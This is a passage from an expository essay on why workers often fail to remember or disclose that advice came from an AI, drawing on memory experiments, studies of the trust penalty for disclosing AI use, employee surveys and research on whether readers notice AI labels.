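Even when cases are attached, someone has to read them, because many of the bad citations in Kansas and Pennsylvania were to real cases that did not support the argument or did not contain the quoted words. A reviewer who has the text can find this out in minutes, so the duty to check is unusually easy to fulfil in law. Much workplace advice has no such text to check against. For example, a colleague who hears that a database timeout should be thirty seconds cannot look up whether that number is right for a particular service. When advice is hard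 to check, people have to rely more on knowing where it came from, so omitting its origin probably does more harm than it did to these lawyers.

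## An experiment on remembering what one wrote with AI

Workers can tell colleagues that advice came from an AI only if they remember that it did. Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people develop ideas with and without a chatbot and asked them a week later which ones the chatbot had helped with. Participants usually remembered an idea as their own when the chatbot had supplied it but they had put it into words themselves.

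### How the experiment worked

The participants were adults in the US and the UK, and three-quarters of them used AI tools at least several times a week. In the first session, each participant worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans or help workers spot scam emails. They entered five ideas for each problem, using one to three keywords per idea, and then wrote a sentence elaborating on each of the forty ideas.

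Participants could use a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When it was on, they could only paste in its text and delete parts of it. When it was off, they had to type and could not paste. In this two-by-two design, every participant produced four kinds of item, because either the participant or the AI could supply the idea, and either could supply the sentence. One participant, for example, took the idea "Resilient Infrastructure" from the chatbot and wrote an unaided sentence about roads and buildings that withstand storms.

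About six days later, participants saw sixty sentences, each with the problem it addressed but without the original keywords. Forty were their own from the first session, and twenty were new to them. They said whether they remembered working on each one. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how sure they were of each answer. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory of their earlier work, so few are likely to have kept notes.

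### What participants remembered

The table gives the estimated accuracy for each kind of item and participants' average confidence (0 to 100) about the source of the idea.

| Idea | Sentence | Named the idea's source correctly | Confidence about the idea's source | Named the sentence's source correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 85.2 | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 80.0 | 79.0% |
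| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.3 | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 78.9 | 89.2% |

Participants claimed as their own about 62% of the AI ideas that they had elaborated themselves. This is worse than chance, since guessing would give 50%.

Zindulka and colleagues summarise the results as odds, which fall by a larger percentage than accuracy does. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are $p/(1-p)$. For ideas in all-human work, the odds are 0.924/0.076, or about 12 correct answers for every wrong one. For AI ideas that participants elaborated, they are 0.377/0.623, or about 0.6 to one. The odds are therefore 95% lower, while accuracy fell by 55 percentage points, from 92.4% to 37.7%. A reader who took "95% lower" to refer to accuracy would think participants were right only about 5% of the time. When the person had the idea and the AI wrote the sentence, the odds were 86% lower and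 accuracy fell by 28 points.

The difference between odds and accuracy matters even more for sentences, where accuracy stayed high. The odds of naming a sentence's source correctly were 65% lower when only the idea came from AI and 63% lower when only the sentence did, but accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points in each case. When AI supplied both the idea and the sentence, accuracy was 13 points lower for ideas than in all-human work, but only 2 points lower for sentences.

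These percentages are estimates from a statistical model. Participants' overall scores were lower than the estimates suggest, especially for sentences (72.8%), so the differences between kinds of item are more informative than the exact levels.

AI also made people more likely to forget an item altogether. They recognised an estimated 97.6% of items they had produced alone, but 87.9% of those where AI had supplied both parts.

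### Why mixed work was hardest

Zindulka and colleagues conclude that people remember sources better when they work consistently, either with AI throughout or without it, but guessing may be a simpler explanation for the results. Participants saw only the sentence at the test, so those who had forgotten where the idea came from could guess based on who seemed to have written the sentence. That guess would be right only when the idea and the sentence came from the same source.

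Participants' answers about the idea and the sentence were strongly linked, and 58% of participants mentioned using writing style as a clue. The researchers doubt that style explains much of the accuracy, because people in other studies could barely tell AI text from human text. But these participants only had to tell a chatbot's sentences from their own, and most used AI often. If they did guess this way, handing a whole task to an AI would make their guesses more accurate without improving their memory.

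### Separating memory from guessing

The researchers also used a model like the one Bell and colleagues applied to advertisements. Let $d$ again be the probability of remembering the source of a recognised item, and let $a$ now be the probability of guessing "with AI" when the source is forgotten. For a recognised item whose idea came from AI, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P = d + (1-d)\,a.$$

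For ideas, $d$ was .39 and $a$ was .43, so the expected share of correct answers is .39 + .61 × .43 ≈ .65. About two-fifths of those correct answers would be lucky guesses. Participants remembered the sources of sentences better, with $d$ at .62, probably because they had the sentences in front of them.

According to the model, when people had forgotten where an idea came from, they tended to guess that it was their own, but when they had forgotten the source of a sentence, they guessed the AI 60% of the time. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that this is because a bare idea resembles one's own thoughts, while a fluent sentence resembles a chatbot's output.

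The model cannot explain the poor results for mixed work, though, because the researchers estimated a single value of $d$ for all ideas, whoever supplied them. With average memory, participants would have been right about 39% of the time even if all their guesses were wrong. They scored slightly lower than that on AI ideas they had elaborated, so they probably remembered the sources of those ideas worse than average.

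### Overconfidence

At the end, participants estimated what share of the sources they had named correctly. Their estimates exceeded their actual scores by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These percentages are relative to the actual scores, so someone who was right 70% of the time and overestimated by 12% would guess about 78%.

That is modest, but the estimates were poor predictors of who had done well. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was only .13 for ideas, which was not statistically significant, and .25 for sentences. In mixed work, participants were also about as confident in their wrong answers about ideas as in their right ones. They rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on the AI ideas they had elaborated, although they were wrong about most of them. A manager who asks an employee whether they are sure they came up with an idea themselves would therefore learn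 little from a confident yes.

### Cryptomnesia

In their review *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, Gingerich and Sullivan (2013) define *cryptomnesia*, or unconscious plagiarism, as claiming someone else's idea as one's own without remembering having encountered it before.

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy first tested unconscious plagiarism experimentally in 1989. Groups of four students took turns naming examples of a category. Each student then tried to recall their own answers, and afterward to think of new ones that nobody had given. According to a textbook account quoted in The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014), 75% of participants plagiarised at least once when recalling their own answers, and 70% did when giving new ones. The share of answers that were plagiarised was much lower. *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (Elliman, 2009) gives a rate of 9% for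 the supposedly new answers.

Brown and Murphy required a fixed number of answers, so some participants may have filled the gaps with answers they knew were not theirs. Many later experiments let people leave blanks, and they still gave other people's answers as their own. Landau and Marsh (1997), in *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm*, found that people claimed more of a partner's solutions when these were hard to tell from their own. People also claim answers from machines. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had. But the task was also different, so the computer may not explain the increase.

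### Working on an idea makes it feel like one's own

Experiments at the University of Plymouth come closest to testing what happens when a person elaborates an AI's idea. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005) had participants improve some of their group's ideas, imagine some, and only hear the rest again. A week later, participants were more likely to claim other people's ideas as their own if they had improved them, but imagining the ideas did not have this effect. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, where they offered money for avoiding plagiarism, and Elliman reports that nobody earned it.

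Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, repeated the experiment with unusual uses for objects such as bricks and paper clips. When participants tried to recall their own ideas a week later, they wrongly included some from other people in the group. On average, these were about 1.4 of the twelve they had improved, 0.5 of the twelve they had imagined and 0.3 of the twelve they had not encountered again.

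The Plymouth researchers also tested whether people claim ideas they have improved because those ideas become more detailed, seem better or feel more personal. People did not claim more ideas when they imagined more detailed versions that someone else had already written. Telling them that judges had rated an idea highly did not make them more likely to recall it as theirs, and they claimed ideas just as often after improving them for an older person as for themselves. Perfect and Stark therefore favour an explanation based on the source monitoring framework. Improving an idea takes the same kind of mental effort as having one, and people use memories of that effort as a sign that an idea was theirs.

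If this also holds for AI, an engineer who adapts an agent's answer to the team's service and explains it in their own words is more likely to later claim it as their own than one who pastes it unchanged. The more careful engineer would then be more likely to forget where the advice came from. The effect may also build up, since in one of the earlier Plymouth studies people who improved ideas twice claimed up to 13 times as many.

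People in these experiments claimed far fewer ideas than the 62% in the AI study, but they had to recall the ideas unprompted, while Zindulka and colleagues showed participants a sentence and made them choose. The AI study also had no group who worked with a human partner, so it doesn't show that people claim an AI's ideas more readily than a colleague's.

Asking people directly about sources prevents some errors. *Unconscious Plagiarism Within the Couple* (Shearer, 2004) describes an earlier experiment in which 21% of participants' supposedly new solutions repeated old ones. When asked where these solutions had come from, participants wrongly claimed no more than about 6% as their own. Many apparently knew the source but didn't use that knowledge while trying to think of something new. Direct questions work less well for ideas that people have improved. According to a summary in *Plagiarism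 and unethical practices in literature*, people still claimed more of these ideas even when asked explicitly about sources. Zindulka and colleagues also asked directly. Asking "Where did that come from?" in a meeting may therefore recover the origin of something a worker only read, but not of something they have since reworked.

### Crediting the AI for one's own ideas

People also make the opposite mistake. When participants in the AI study had an idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence, they credited the AI with the idea 36% of the time.

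Mistakes in both directions are common between people as well. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) had pairs of people take turns naming members of categories, then asked them to recall either their own answers or their partner's. Of the answers they recalled after a day, people attributed 13.6% of their own to their partner and 9.0% of their partner's to themselves. After a week, the rates were 27.3% and 24.3%. The researchers found no reliable difference between the two rates across their experiments, which counts against the view that people simply remember in their own favour.

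Hollins and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people credited their own ideas to a partner more often than they claimed the partner's ideas as their own. The pattern reversed for ideas they had worked on improving. The AI study fits this, since participants tended to credit an idea to whoever had put it into words.

An engineer might find the right timeout by testing a service, ask an AI to write up the result, and later remember the number as coming from the AI. Colleagues could then discount a tested recommendation, or search a chat log for reasoning that was never there. Zindulka points out in the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026) that workers may also underrate themselves.

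### From ideas to workplace advice

The experiment tested people's memory of their own work with an AI, so it covers only the person who first passes the advice on. The figures above don't show how well a colleague who only reads the result would remember its source.

The results suggest that the origin of an AI's idea can be lost before a colleague hears the idea, when an engineer sincerely believes it is their own and presents it that way. A rule requiring disclosure would not help, because the engineer would believe they were following it. The University of Bayreuth therefore recommends documenting the process from the start instead of asking people about it afterward.

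However, advice may be easier to trace than ideas. Participants were brainstorming about familiar problems and could have thought of many of the chatbot's suggestions themselves. Someone who asks an AI about a database timeout usually doesn't know the answer, and may remember not knowing it. They may also have had one memorable exchange, whereas the participants produced forty items in a session averaging 75 minutes. A worker who consults an AI all day is more like the participants.

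People do sometimes claim others' advice as their own, though. Shearer had 35 dating couples advise each other on personal problems, then asked each person for their own solutions and where these had come from. Some claimed their partner's advice within the same session, more often in areas where they felt more experienced than their partner. Senior engineers might likewise be especially prone to claiming an agent's advice on their own specialty. The evidence for this is thin, since the experimenters reworded the advice and made some up when a partner offered too little.

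Participants in the AI study also could not check their chat history, whereas workers often can. An engineer who is unsure where an idea came from can find out by checking the history, but one who confidently remembers having the idea has no reason to look.

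## Why employees leave out that they used AI

An engineer who remembers that an agent supplied a number may still post it without saying so. Experiments suggest that people trust a colleague less once they know the colleague used AI, which may be one reason for the omission. Whoever discloses the origin loses some trust, while most of the benefit goes to the people who use the advice later.

### The rely-or-verify game

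Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker published six studies of this effect in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. According to Blizovsky's Hebrew article *Using AI at Work Harms Managers' Trust in Employees* (2026), five were games played for real money, and the sixth was a field study of academic supervisors who assessed graduate students' actual work.

*Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes a game in which researchers first had people write a social media post promoting a university research platform. These workers could produce the post however they liked, then reported how many minutes they spent on it. A commercial detection tool classified each post as the worker's own writing, a language model's, or copied from another person.

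In the first study, 392 full-time managers, who averaged 10.5 years of supervisory experience, then acted as the workers' bosses. They were told how the software had classified a post but never saw the post itself. They chose between relying on the worker's report of the time spent and paying to check it. A manager who relied on an honest report earned $1.50, and the worker earned $0.75. A manager who relied on an exaggerated report earned nothing, while the worker could earn up to $1.50. A manager who checked was left with $1.00.

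The estimated probability that a manager would rely on the report was 68% when the worker had written the post, 24% when a language model had written it, and 11% when the post was plagiarised. Managers therefore treated using AI as closer to plagiarism than to honest work. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the managers thought the worker was.

These percentages show how many managers took the gamble, not how honest they thought the workers were. Let $p$ be the probability, in a manager's opinion, that the report is honest. Relying on it earns $1.50p$ dollars on average. If checking always leaves $1.00, whatever it reveals, a manager who cares only about the money should rely on the report when

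$$1.50\,p > 1.00, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

A manager who puts the chance of honesty at 70% should therefore rely on the report, and one who puts it at 60% should check it. If many managers were near that threshold, a small loss of confidence could explain much of the 44-point gap, although a large loss would produce the same choices.

The managers may also have been judging this particular report of time spent. A chatbot can write a promotional post in seconds, so a worker who used one had more room to exaggerate how long it took. Even a manager who thought AI users were as honest as anyone else would have had reason to check. But trust also fell on standard survey measures, and the academic supervisors in the field study also trusted students less for using AI. The room to exaggerate probably explains part of the 68% and 24% figures, but not the whole effect.

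### When people disclose it themselves

The managers in the game learned about the AI from software. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) studied people who disclosed their own AI use, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The people disclosing included an instructor who had used AI for grading and a job applicant who had used it on a cover letter. Disclosure lowered trust in every experiment, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

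Disclosing AI use lowered trust even among participants with professional expertise, such as legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Schilke and Reimann write in an essay on a University of Arizona website that a positive view of technology shrank the penalty only slightly. EGADE's *I Use AI at Work* reports that the penalty also persisted however people framed the disclosure, so an engineer who writes "the agent suggested this, but I read it over" would probably still lose some trust.

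Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), at Duke University, found that peers also judge employees who use AI tools harshly, seeing them as less competent and less motivated (reported in Shein, 2025, *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers*). This finding is closer to the engineer's situation than the experiments with managers, because the people reading a team channel are mostly peers.

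Managers also lose trust when they use AI to write to their staff. Digital Watch's *Employees trust managers less when emails use AI* describes a study of workplace emails in which 83% of respondents rated managers as sincere when AI had helped a little, but only 40% did when it had helped a lot. Respondents minded less when the email was factual. They objected especially to AI-written congratulations, and PsyPost reports that some called the heavily AI-written messages "lazy" or "dishonest". A message about a database timeout is factual, so the engineer may lose less trust by disclosing AI use than a manager who admits that a chatbot wrote a thank-you note to the team.

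Coworkers may also penalize advice less than finished work because asking an agent about a timeout is a way of looking something up, whereas handing in a chatbot's post means skipping the assigned task. They may see asking the agent as no lazier than reading the manual. This is a guess, which an experiment could test by having engineers rate a colleague who passes on the same recommendation from an agent, a manual or another engineer.

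*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke, 2026) concludes that disclosing AI use lowers trust by raising doubts about legitimacy, meaning whether using AI is a proper way to do the work. If that is right, the loss of trust depends partly on what a workplace considers proper, which an employer can influence.

### Who pays for disclosure

If the engineer writes "the agent suggests thirty seconds", the colleague who later changes the setting knows to ask whether anyone has tried that number on this service. The engineer gains little from that check and may look lazy or less able. Economists call this kind of benefit to others a positive externality, and people left to choose for themselves tend to do too little of what produces it.

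Naming the agent may spare the engineer some of the blame if the setting causes an outage. But that protection matters only if the advice fails, while the loss of trust is immediate.

Silence has its own risk, which is that somebody finds out. Let $d$ be the cost of disclosing, $e$ the cost of exposure after keeping quiet, and $q$ the probability of exposure. For an employee who considers only their own reputation, silence is cheaper when

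$$q\,e < d.$$

If being found out hurt an employee three times as much as disclosing their AI use, staying silent would still hurt them less on average as long as the chance of being found out was below one in three. For two lines about a timeout, the chance is probably far lower, since people do little better than guessing when they judge whether an AI wrote a short text.

It is hard to tell from these experiments whether workers do lose more trust when their AI use is exposed than when they disclose it. The software in the Meyers game exposed workers' use of AI, but they had been free to use it and had not denied doing so, so the managers did not catch anyone hiding it. Comparing the loss of trust in that game with the loss Schilke and Reimann found wouldn't settle the question, because the two teams measured trust differently. A better test would show managers the same piece of work under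 three conditions: the worker admits using AI, says nothing, or says nothing and a detector then flags the work.

Being found out is probably worse for an employee than disclosing the use of AI, because the employee has also concealed it. Few people ask where advice came from while it works, so hidden AI use comes to light mostly when something has gone wrong, as it did for the lawyer whose outline contained invented cases. The employee then has to answer for the mistake as well as the concealment.

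Coworkers' uncertainty about whether AI was used seems to protect employees who don't mention it. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had people play two-player games that tested trust, fairness and cooperation. Players trusted and cooperated less when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision. But Petrova (2026) reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that players behaved normally when they were unsure whether an AI was involved, and often secretly used it themselves. Letting ChatGPT decide how to treat someone is different from asking it for advice, but the result suggests that a vague possibility of AI use harms trust in the sender much less than a clear statement does.

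### How many employees keep quiet

Several surveys suggest that employees often don't disclose their AI use, but the surveys measure different things. *The New Phase of AI Adoption is All About Behaviors* (Holtz and Hobson, 2026) cites a survey of 2,000 working adults for Arden University, in which 53% did not tell their supervisors how they use AI. Ynetnews' *Half of employees hide their use of AI from managers* is based on an older survey of more than 17,000 employees. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit secretly using AI tools that their employers ban.

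None of these figures measures how many employees present an AI's output as their own. People can talk openly about using AI without saying which answers came from it, or label every AI answer they post without ever discussing their habits with a supervisor. To estimate how often employees leave out an answer's origin, a survey would have to ask about particular messages, with a question such as "Think of the last time you passed on an answer from an AI. Did you say where it came from?" Even this would miss people who had forgotten that the answer came from an AI.

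The figures also group together people with different motives. Disclosing the use of a banned tool means admitting to breaking a rule, which is riskier than seeming a little lazy. *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses* (Cawley, 2026) links the secrecy to fear of losing one's job. The employees in the Ynetnews article worried that managers would fill the time they saved with more work. This worry has some basis. Holtz and Hobson cite a survey of about 1,100 US employees by Hubstaff, a company that sells time-tracking software, in which 46% of AI users said their expected workload had grown since they started using AI and only 5% said it had shrunk.

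Many employees may leave out that they used AI because they don't think it is worth mentioning, rather than because they want to hide it. People rarely mention that they used a search engine, and an engineer may see an agent the same way. The email study gives some support for this, since respondents judged their own use of AI more kindly than their supervisors' use, and people who think their own use is harmless have little reason to mention it. Making disclosure safer would not change these employees' behaviour, but telling them why the recipient needs to know might.

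### Workslop and unprompted suspicion

Recipients can sometimes guess that a coworker used AI, which makes the omission matter less. Some AI-made work, commonly called *workslop*, looks polished but has so little substance that the recipient has to fix or redo it. In the Arden University survey, 46% of workers said they fix colleagues' AI mistakes, so they must at least believe that an AI made them. Fixing these mistakes takes them about seven hours a week on average.

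Some bosses also say they recognise AI text in messages from their staff. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the head of a tech recruiting company who banned AI for internal communication because she was receiving so many obviously AI-written Slack messages. Another chief executive threatened to fire the next person who sent unedited ChatGPT text.

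Recipients may notice AI use even when the sender doesn't mention it. Unlike participants in detection experiments, they know their colleagues' usual style, so they can tell that a colleague used AI when that person suddenly writes five tidy paragraphs about a small question.

But recipients can count only the AI-written messages they notice. A manager who spots ten can't know how many others seemed normal. The ones that stand out are probably long, vague and unedited, and recipients would have distrusted them anyway. A short, specific and wrong answer about a timeout doesn't look like workslop, and neither did the lawyers' invented cases.

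People who haven't used AI also come under suspicion. An employee who writes formally, or who is careful about grammar in a second language, may lose colleagues' trust. Herrera (2026) reports in *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* that low-quality AI output erodes trust between colleagues. If people start to suspect everyone's work, employees have less to lose by disclosing, because they are no longer fully trusted when they stay silent. Disclosing may also help them, since people who say when they used AI are more believable when they say they did the work themselves. This only works if colleagues notice the habit over time, but the experiments mostly measured reactions to a single disclosure.

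### Making disclosure safe

Meyers and colleagues found that managers penalised employees who used AI, even when the managers used AI themselves and whether or not the task was important. Of the workplace conditions they tested, only an explicit policy encouraging AI made the penalty statistically insignificant. Blizovsky reports that permitting AI was not enough to do this. The penalty also remained when the employer had no policy, and Holtz concludes that having no policy works like a ban.

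Tangermann reports that employees lose trust even where employers encourage AI, which conflicts with the other three accounts, all of which agree with one another. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Chance could plausibly explain a result that isn't statistically significant, so a modest penalty may remain even under an encouraging policy.

The policy result fits Schilke's explanation. An employer who encourages AI tells managers that using it is a proper way to work, whereas managers can't infer from their own habits what the organisation expects of others. The result also counts somewhat against the idea that managers were only worried about exaggerated time reports, because a chatbot writes just as fast under any policy.

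Requiring employees to use AI can lead them to submit queries just to meet the requirement. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that told about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many stopped just at the target, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. When the company later halved the target, queries fell by 30%, and about nine-tenths of the drop came from repeated or off-task queries. The number of useful queries hardly changed, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

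Under such a rule, employees have a reason to exaggerate their use of AI. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) likewise reports that employees under pressure to use AI are lying about how much it helps them. A worker might then knowingly credit an agent with a number the worker found without it. The company could not detect this from its query counts, which show how often people used the assistant but not which advice came from it.

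Trust in the employer probably matters too, but the evidence is mixed. Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers found that mistrust of an organisation makes workers less open about using AI, according to USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?*. Yet AMA's *Your Biggest AI Innovators Might Be Breaking the Rules* (2026), based on a survey of 1,365 professionals, reports that employees' trust in their managers to use AI fairly has risen while their use of unapproved tools has grown rapidly. Employees may trust their own manager and still not want to admit breaking a company rule. An employer that wants to know where advice came from could promise not to punish employees for naming an unapproved tool, at least if they gave it no confidential data.

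George Fox University (2026) advises leaders to make it safe for employees to ask questions about AI and admit confusion without "AI shaming". This is sensible, but it still leaves each employee to decide whether to mention the AI and accept the penalty for doing so. Before acting on any recommendation, a team could instead ask where it came from and whether anyone has tried it in their workplace. The engineer would then be answering routine questions that colleagues also answer about manuals, old tickets and their own hunches. Someone could still lie about the source, but that is a bigger step than not mentioning it.

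## Experiments on whether readers remember an AI source

An engineer who writes "the agent suggests thirty seconds" still depends on colleagues to notice and remember those words. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 people trivia from AI-written and human-written websites and found no sign that they remembered which statements had come from an AI. They hardly remembered which had come from the human-written websites either, so the result may have little to do with AI. In another experiment, most readers missed a short AI label.

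### The "Who Said What?" method

Most research on AI text asks people to judge who wrote it, which draws their attention to authorship. Metzger and colleagues wanted to know whether people keep track of AI authorship when nobody asks them to. They adapted "Who Said What?", a method from the 1970s that tests whether people spontaneously sort speakers by attributes such as gender or age.

The method uses people's mistakes to infer what they remember. Suppose someone reads on ChatGPT that volleyball comes from Massachusetts, and later can't remember which site it was. If they remember that it was an AI, they will guess another AI site, such as Gemini, rather than Wikipedia. People who remember whether a source was an AI will therefore tend to confuse AI sites with each other, while people who don't will spread their wrong answers evenly over the other sites.

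The participants, German speakers aged 18 to 50, imagined they were looking things up online to prepare for a pub quiz, and read short descriptions of six websites. The researchers had chosen three sites with AI-written content and three with human-written content, but didn't tell participants this. Participants then read 84 statements that most people would be unsure about, each in a simplified screenshot of a randomly chosen site. After an unrelated task, they took a surprise test that mixed the 84 statements with 42 new ones. For each statement, they answered "new" or named one of the six sites.

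### Estimating what people remembered

Someone who answers "Gemini" instead of "ChatGPT" may have remembered that the source was an AI, or may have picked an AI site by luck. They may also have forgotten the statement, guessed that they had seen it before and then guessed a site. Metzger and colleagues separated these possibilities with a *multinomial processing tree*, a model that lists every sequence of remembering and guessing that could produce each answer and gives each step a probability. They then found the probabilities that best fit participants' answers. Unlike the simpler model of memory for advertisements, this one includes a step for people who have forgotten the website but remember what kind it was.

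| Symbol | Probability of | AI sites | Human sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | recognising an old statement as old, or a new one as new | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| $c$ | remembering the exact website of a recognised statement | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| $d$ | remembering whether the site was AI-written or human-written, having forgotten which site it was | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| $b$ | guessing that an unrecognised statement is old | 0.45 | 0.45 |
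| $a$ | guessing an AI site when nothing about the source comes to mind | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The probability that a participant assigns a statement from an AI site to some AI site, whether or not it is the right one, is

$$P = D\,[\,c + (1-c)(d + (1-d)\,a)\,] + (1-D)\,b\,a.$$

With the estimates for AI sites, this is

$$0.79\,[\,0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.51\,] + 0.21 \times 0.45 \times 0.51 \approx 0.45.$$

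Out of 100 statements from AI sites, participants would recognise 79 and remember the website for about one. They would have to guess the source of the other 78, and would choose AI and human sites almost equally often. Of the 21 statements they didn't recognise, they would call about 12 new and guess a site for the rest. Overall, they would attribute about 45 of the 100 statements to an AI site and 43 to a human site.

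The same calculation implies that people assigned about 50% of the statements from human sites to a human site and 39% to an AI site, and called 12% new. They therefore remembered a little about the human sites. For statements from AI sites, they would name the exact website about 16% of the time, compared with about 15% if they guessed at random among the six.

### Memory for the websites was poor overall

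Participants recognised most of the statements, so they had clearly paid attention to them. But they remembered the exact website for only 1% of the statements they recognised from AI sites and 5% of those from human sites. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have failed to remember which sites were AI-written because they weren't paying attention to the websites.

The experiment doesn't show that people forget AI origins more than other origins. The estimate was 0.12 for human sites (standard error 0.05) and 0.00 for AI (standard error 0.06). Only the estimate for human sites was reliably above zero, but the researchers didn't test whether the two estimates differed from each other, and a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

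The cover story may also have made the sources seem unimportant, because a pub quiz contestant needs to remember the right answer but not where they read it. Unlike the participants, a colleague reading a team channel sees far fewer than 84 recommendations in a sitting and usually knows the person posting.

Metzger and colleagues plan a follow-up with American participants and more conspicuous sources. If those participants remember individual websites well but not which ones were AI-written, that would be much better evidence of a problem specific to AI. The researchers also suggest that disclaimers or explicit labels might help people remember which sources were AI.

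### Labels that readers don't notice

A label can only help readers who see it. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 adults in Germany a short text about diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written all the texts, but the researchers included a note saying so, directly below the text, for only half of the participants. Participants rated the text and drafted a WhatsApp message about it to a friend. The researchers then asked them whether the text had mentioned who wrote it.

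Of the 383 people shown the note, 58.5% said that no source had been given. The paper describes the other 41.5% as having noticed the source, but some of them could not say what it was. Only 135 people, or 35% of the 383, could name ChatGPT or AI.

A few people say they saw a label even when there was none. Let $r$ be the share of readers who really remember the label, and $g$ the share of the rest who say yes anyway. The share who say yes is then

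$$y = r + (1-r)\,g, \quad \text{so} \quad r = \frac{y-g}{1-g}.$$

In the group without a note, 6.9% said the text had named a source. If people who missed the note said yes at the same rate, $r$ is (0.415 − 0.069)/(1 − 0.069), or about 37%. This is close to the 35% who could name AI, so probably little more than a third of readers took in the note and still remembered it a few minutes later.

König and colleagues say that most readers ignored the note, but some may have read it and then forgotten it while rating the text and writing the message. A question straight after the text would have helped distinguish between these explanations. The participants may also have been less attentive than people reading advice they need, although all had passed two attention checks.

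Readers with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to identify AI as the source. Each additional year of education raised the odds by about 14%. Age and affinity for technology made no reliable difference. Knowing about databases might therefore help an engineer recognize that a note about a timeout came from AI, but being comfortable with technology may not. A colleague who can't judge the timeout value themselves most needs to know where it came from, but could also be the most likely to miss the label.

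People also rarely passed the label on in their WhatsApp messages. Of the 569 people who wrote one, 17 mentioned AI, four of them while expressing distrust. This 3% is a share of everyone who wrote a message, including those who never saw a note, although König and colleagues describe it as a share of the people who noticed the note. Even if all 17 were among the 135 people who could name AI, only about one in eight of that group passed the information on.

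People remember a more prominent label much better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 adults in the UK discussed a policy issue with a chatbot. One group saw a card with an AI label before the chat and a banner that stayed on screen throughout, and 97.8% of them recalled the label afterward. The label had no measurable effect on how far the chatbot persuaded them.

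In the group without a label, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing one. Nearly everyone in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, so some people may have inferred that there had been a label. Correcting for these false memories in the same way as before still gives an estimate of about 97% who remembered the label. But a worker's statement that advice was labelled is weak evidence that it was, at least when the source was obvious anyway.

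These two experiments differed in more than the label's prominence. A bot's replies constantly remind the person chatting with it that the source is an AI, whereas a person who reads a finished text has only the note. The engineer who consults the agent gets these constant reminders but colleagues who read the pasted answer don't, so the engineer may overestimate how obvious the origin is to them.

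In the incident at Meta, the company cited a disclaimer in the post's footer as evidence that the employee knew a bot had written it. Most readers in the German experiment missed a similar note below a short text, so the footer alone is weak evidence.

### Comparison with advertisements

Students in Bell and colleagues' advertising experiment remembered labels somewhat better than participants in Metzger and colleagues' pub quiz experiment remembered AI sites, but still not well. The students had only two sources to tell apart and had to consider them when rating each claim, whereas the quiz participants had six websites and no reason to think about any of them.

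Bell and colleagues repeated their experiment with 111 other students and left a third of the claims unlabelled. This time, when students recognised an advertising claim, the probability that they remembered its "Advertisement" label was only .08. They recognised about three-quarters of the plausible claims, so they both recognised a plausible advertisement and remembered its label about 6% of the time (.74 × .08 ≈ .06). The probability of remembering the testing institute's label was higher, at .24 for plausible claims and .14 for implausible ones.

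Bell and colleagues suggest that people remember whichever sources are most informative in a given situation, which would explain why their student participants remembered a trustworthy source better than one they should be wary of. The students found unlabelled claims no more credible than advertisements, so they seem to have distrusted product claims by default. The "Advertisement" label therefore added little to what they already assumed, while the institute's name gave them a reason to believe a claim.

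Bell and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder that supports this explanation. Participants read statements by Hans, who always told the truth, Paul, who always lied, and Fritz, who told the truth half the time. They were better at remembering which statements came from Hans and Paul than which came from Fritz, since knowing that Fritz had said something didn't help them decide whether it was true.

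An AI agent whose answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong is a little like Fritz. If a colleague thinks the agent's name doesn't help them judge whether thirty seconds is correct, they have little reason to remember it. They might be more likely to remember "the agent suggested this and nobody has tested it", because they would then know what to do before relying on the number. None of these experiments tested such a label.

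### Remembering a source that somebody else cited

In a workplace, people usually get an AI's answer from a colleague, so they have both the colleague and the AI to remember as sources. Researchers at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany have studied something similar in group learning, where students benefit from remembering which partner told them what.

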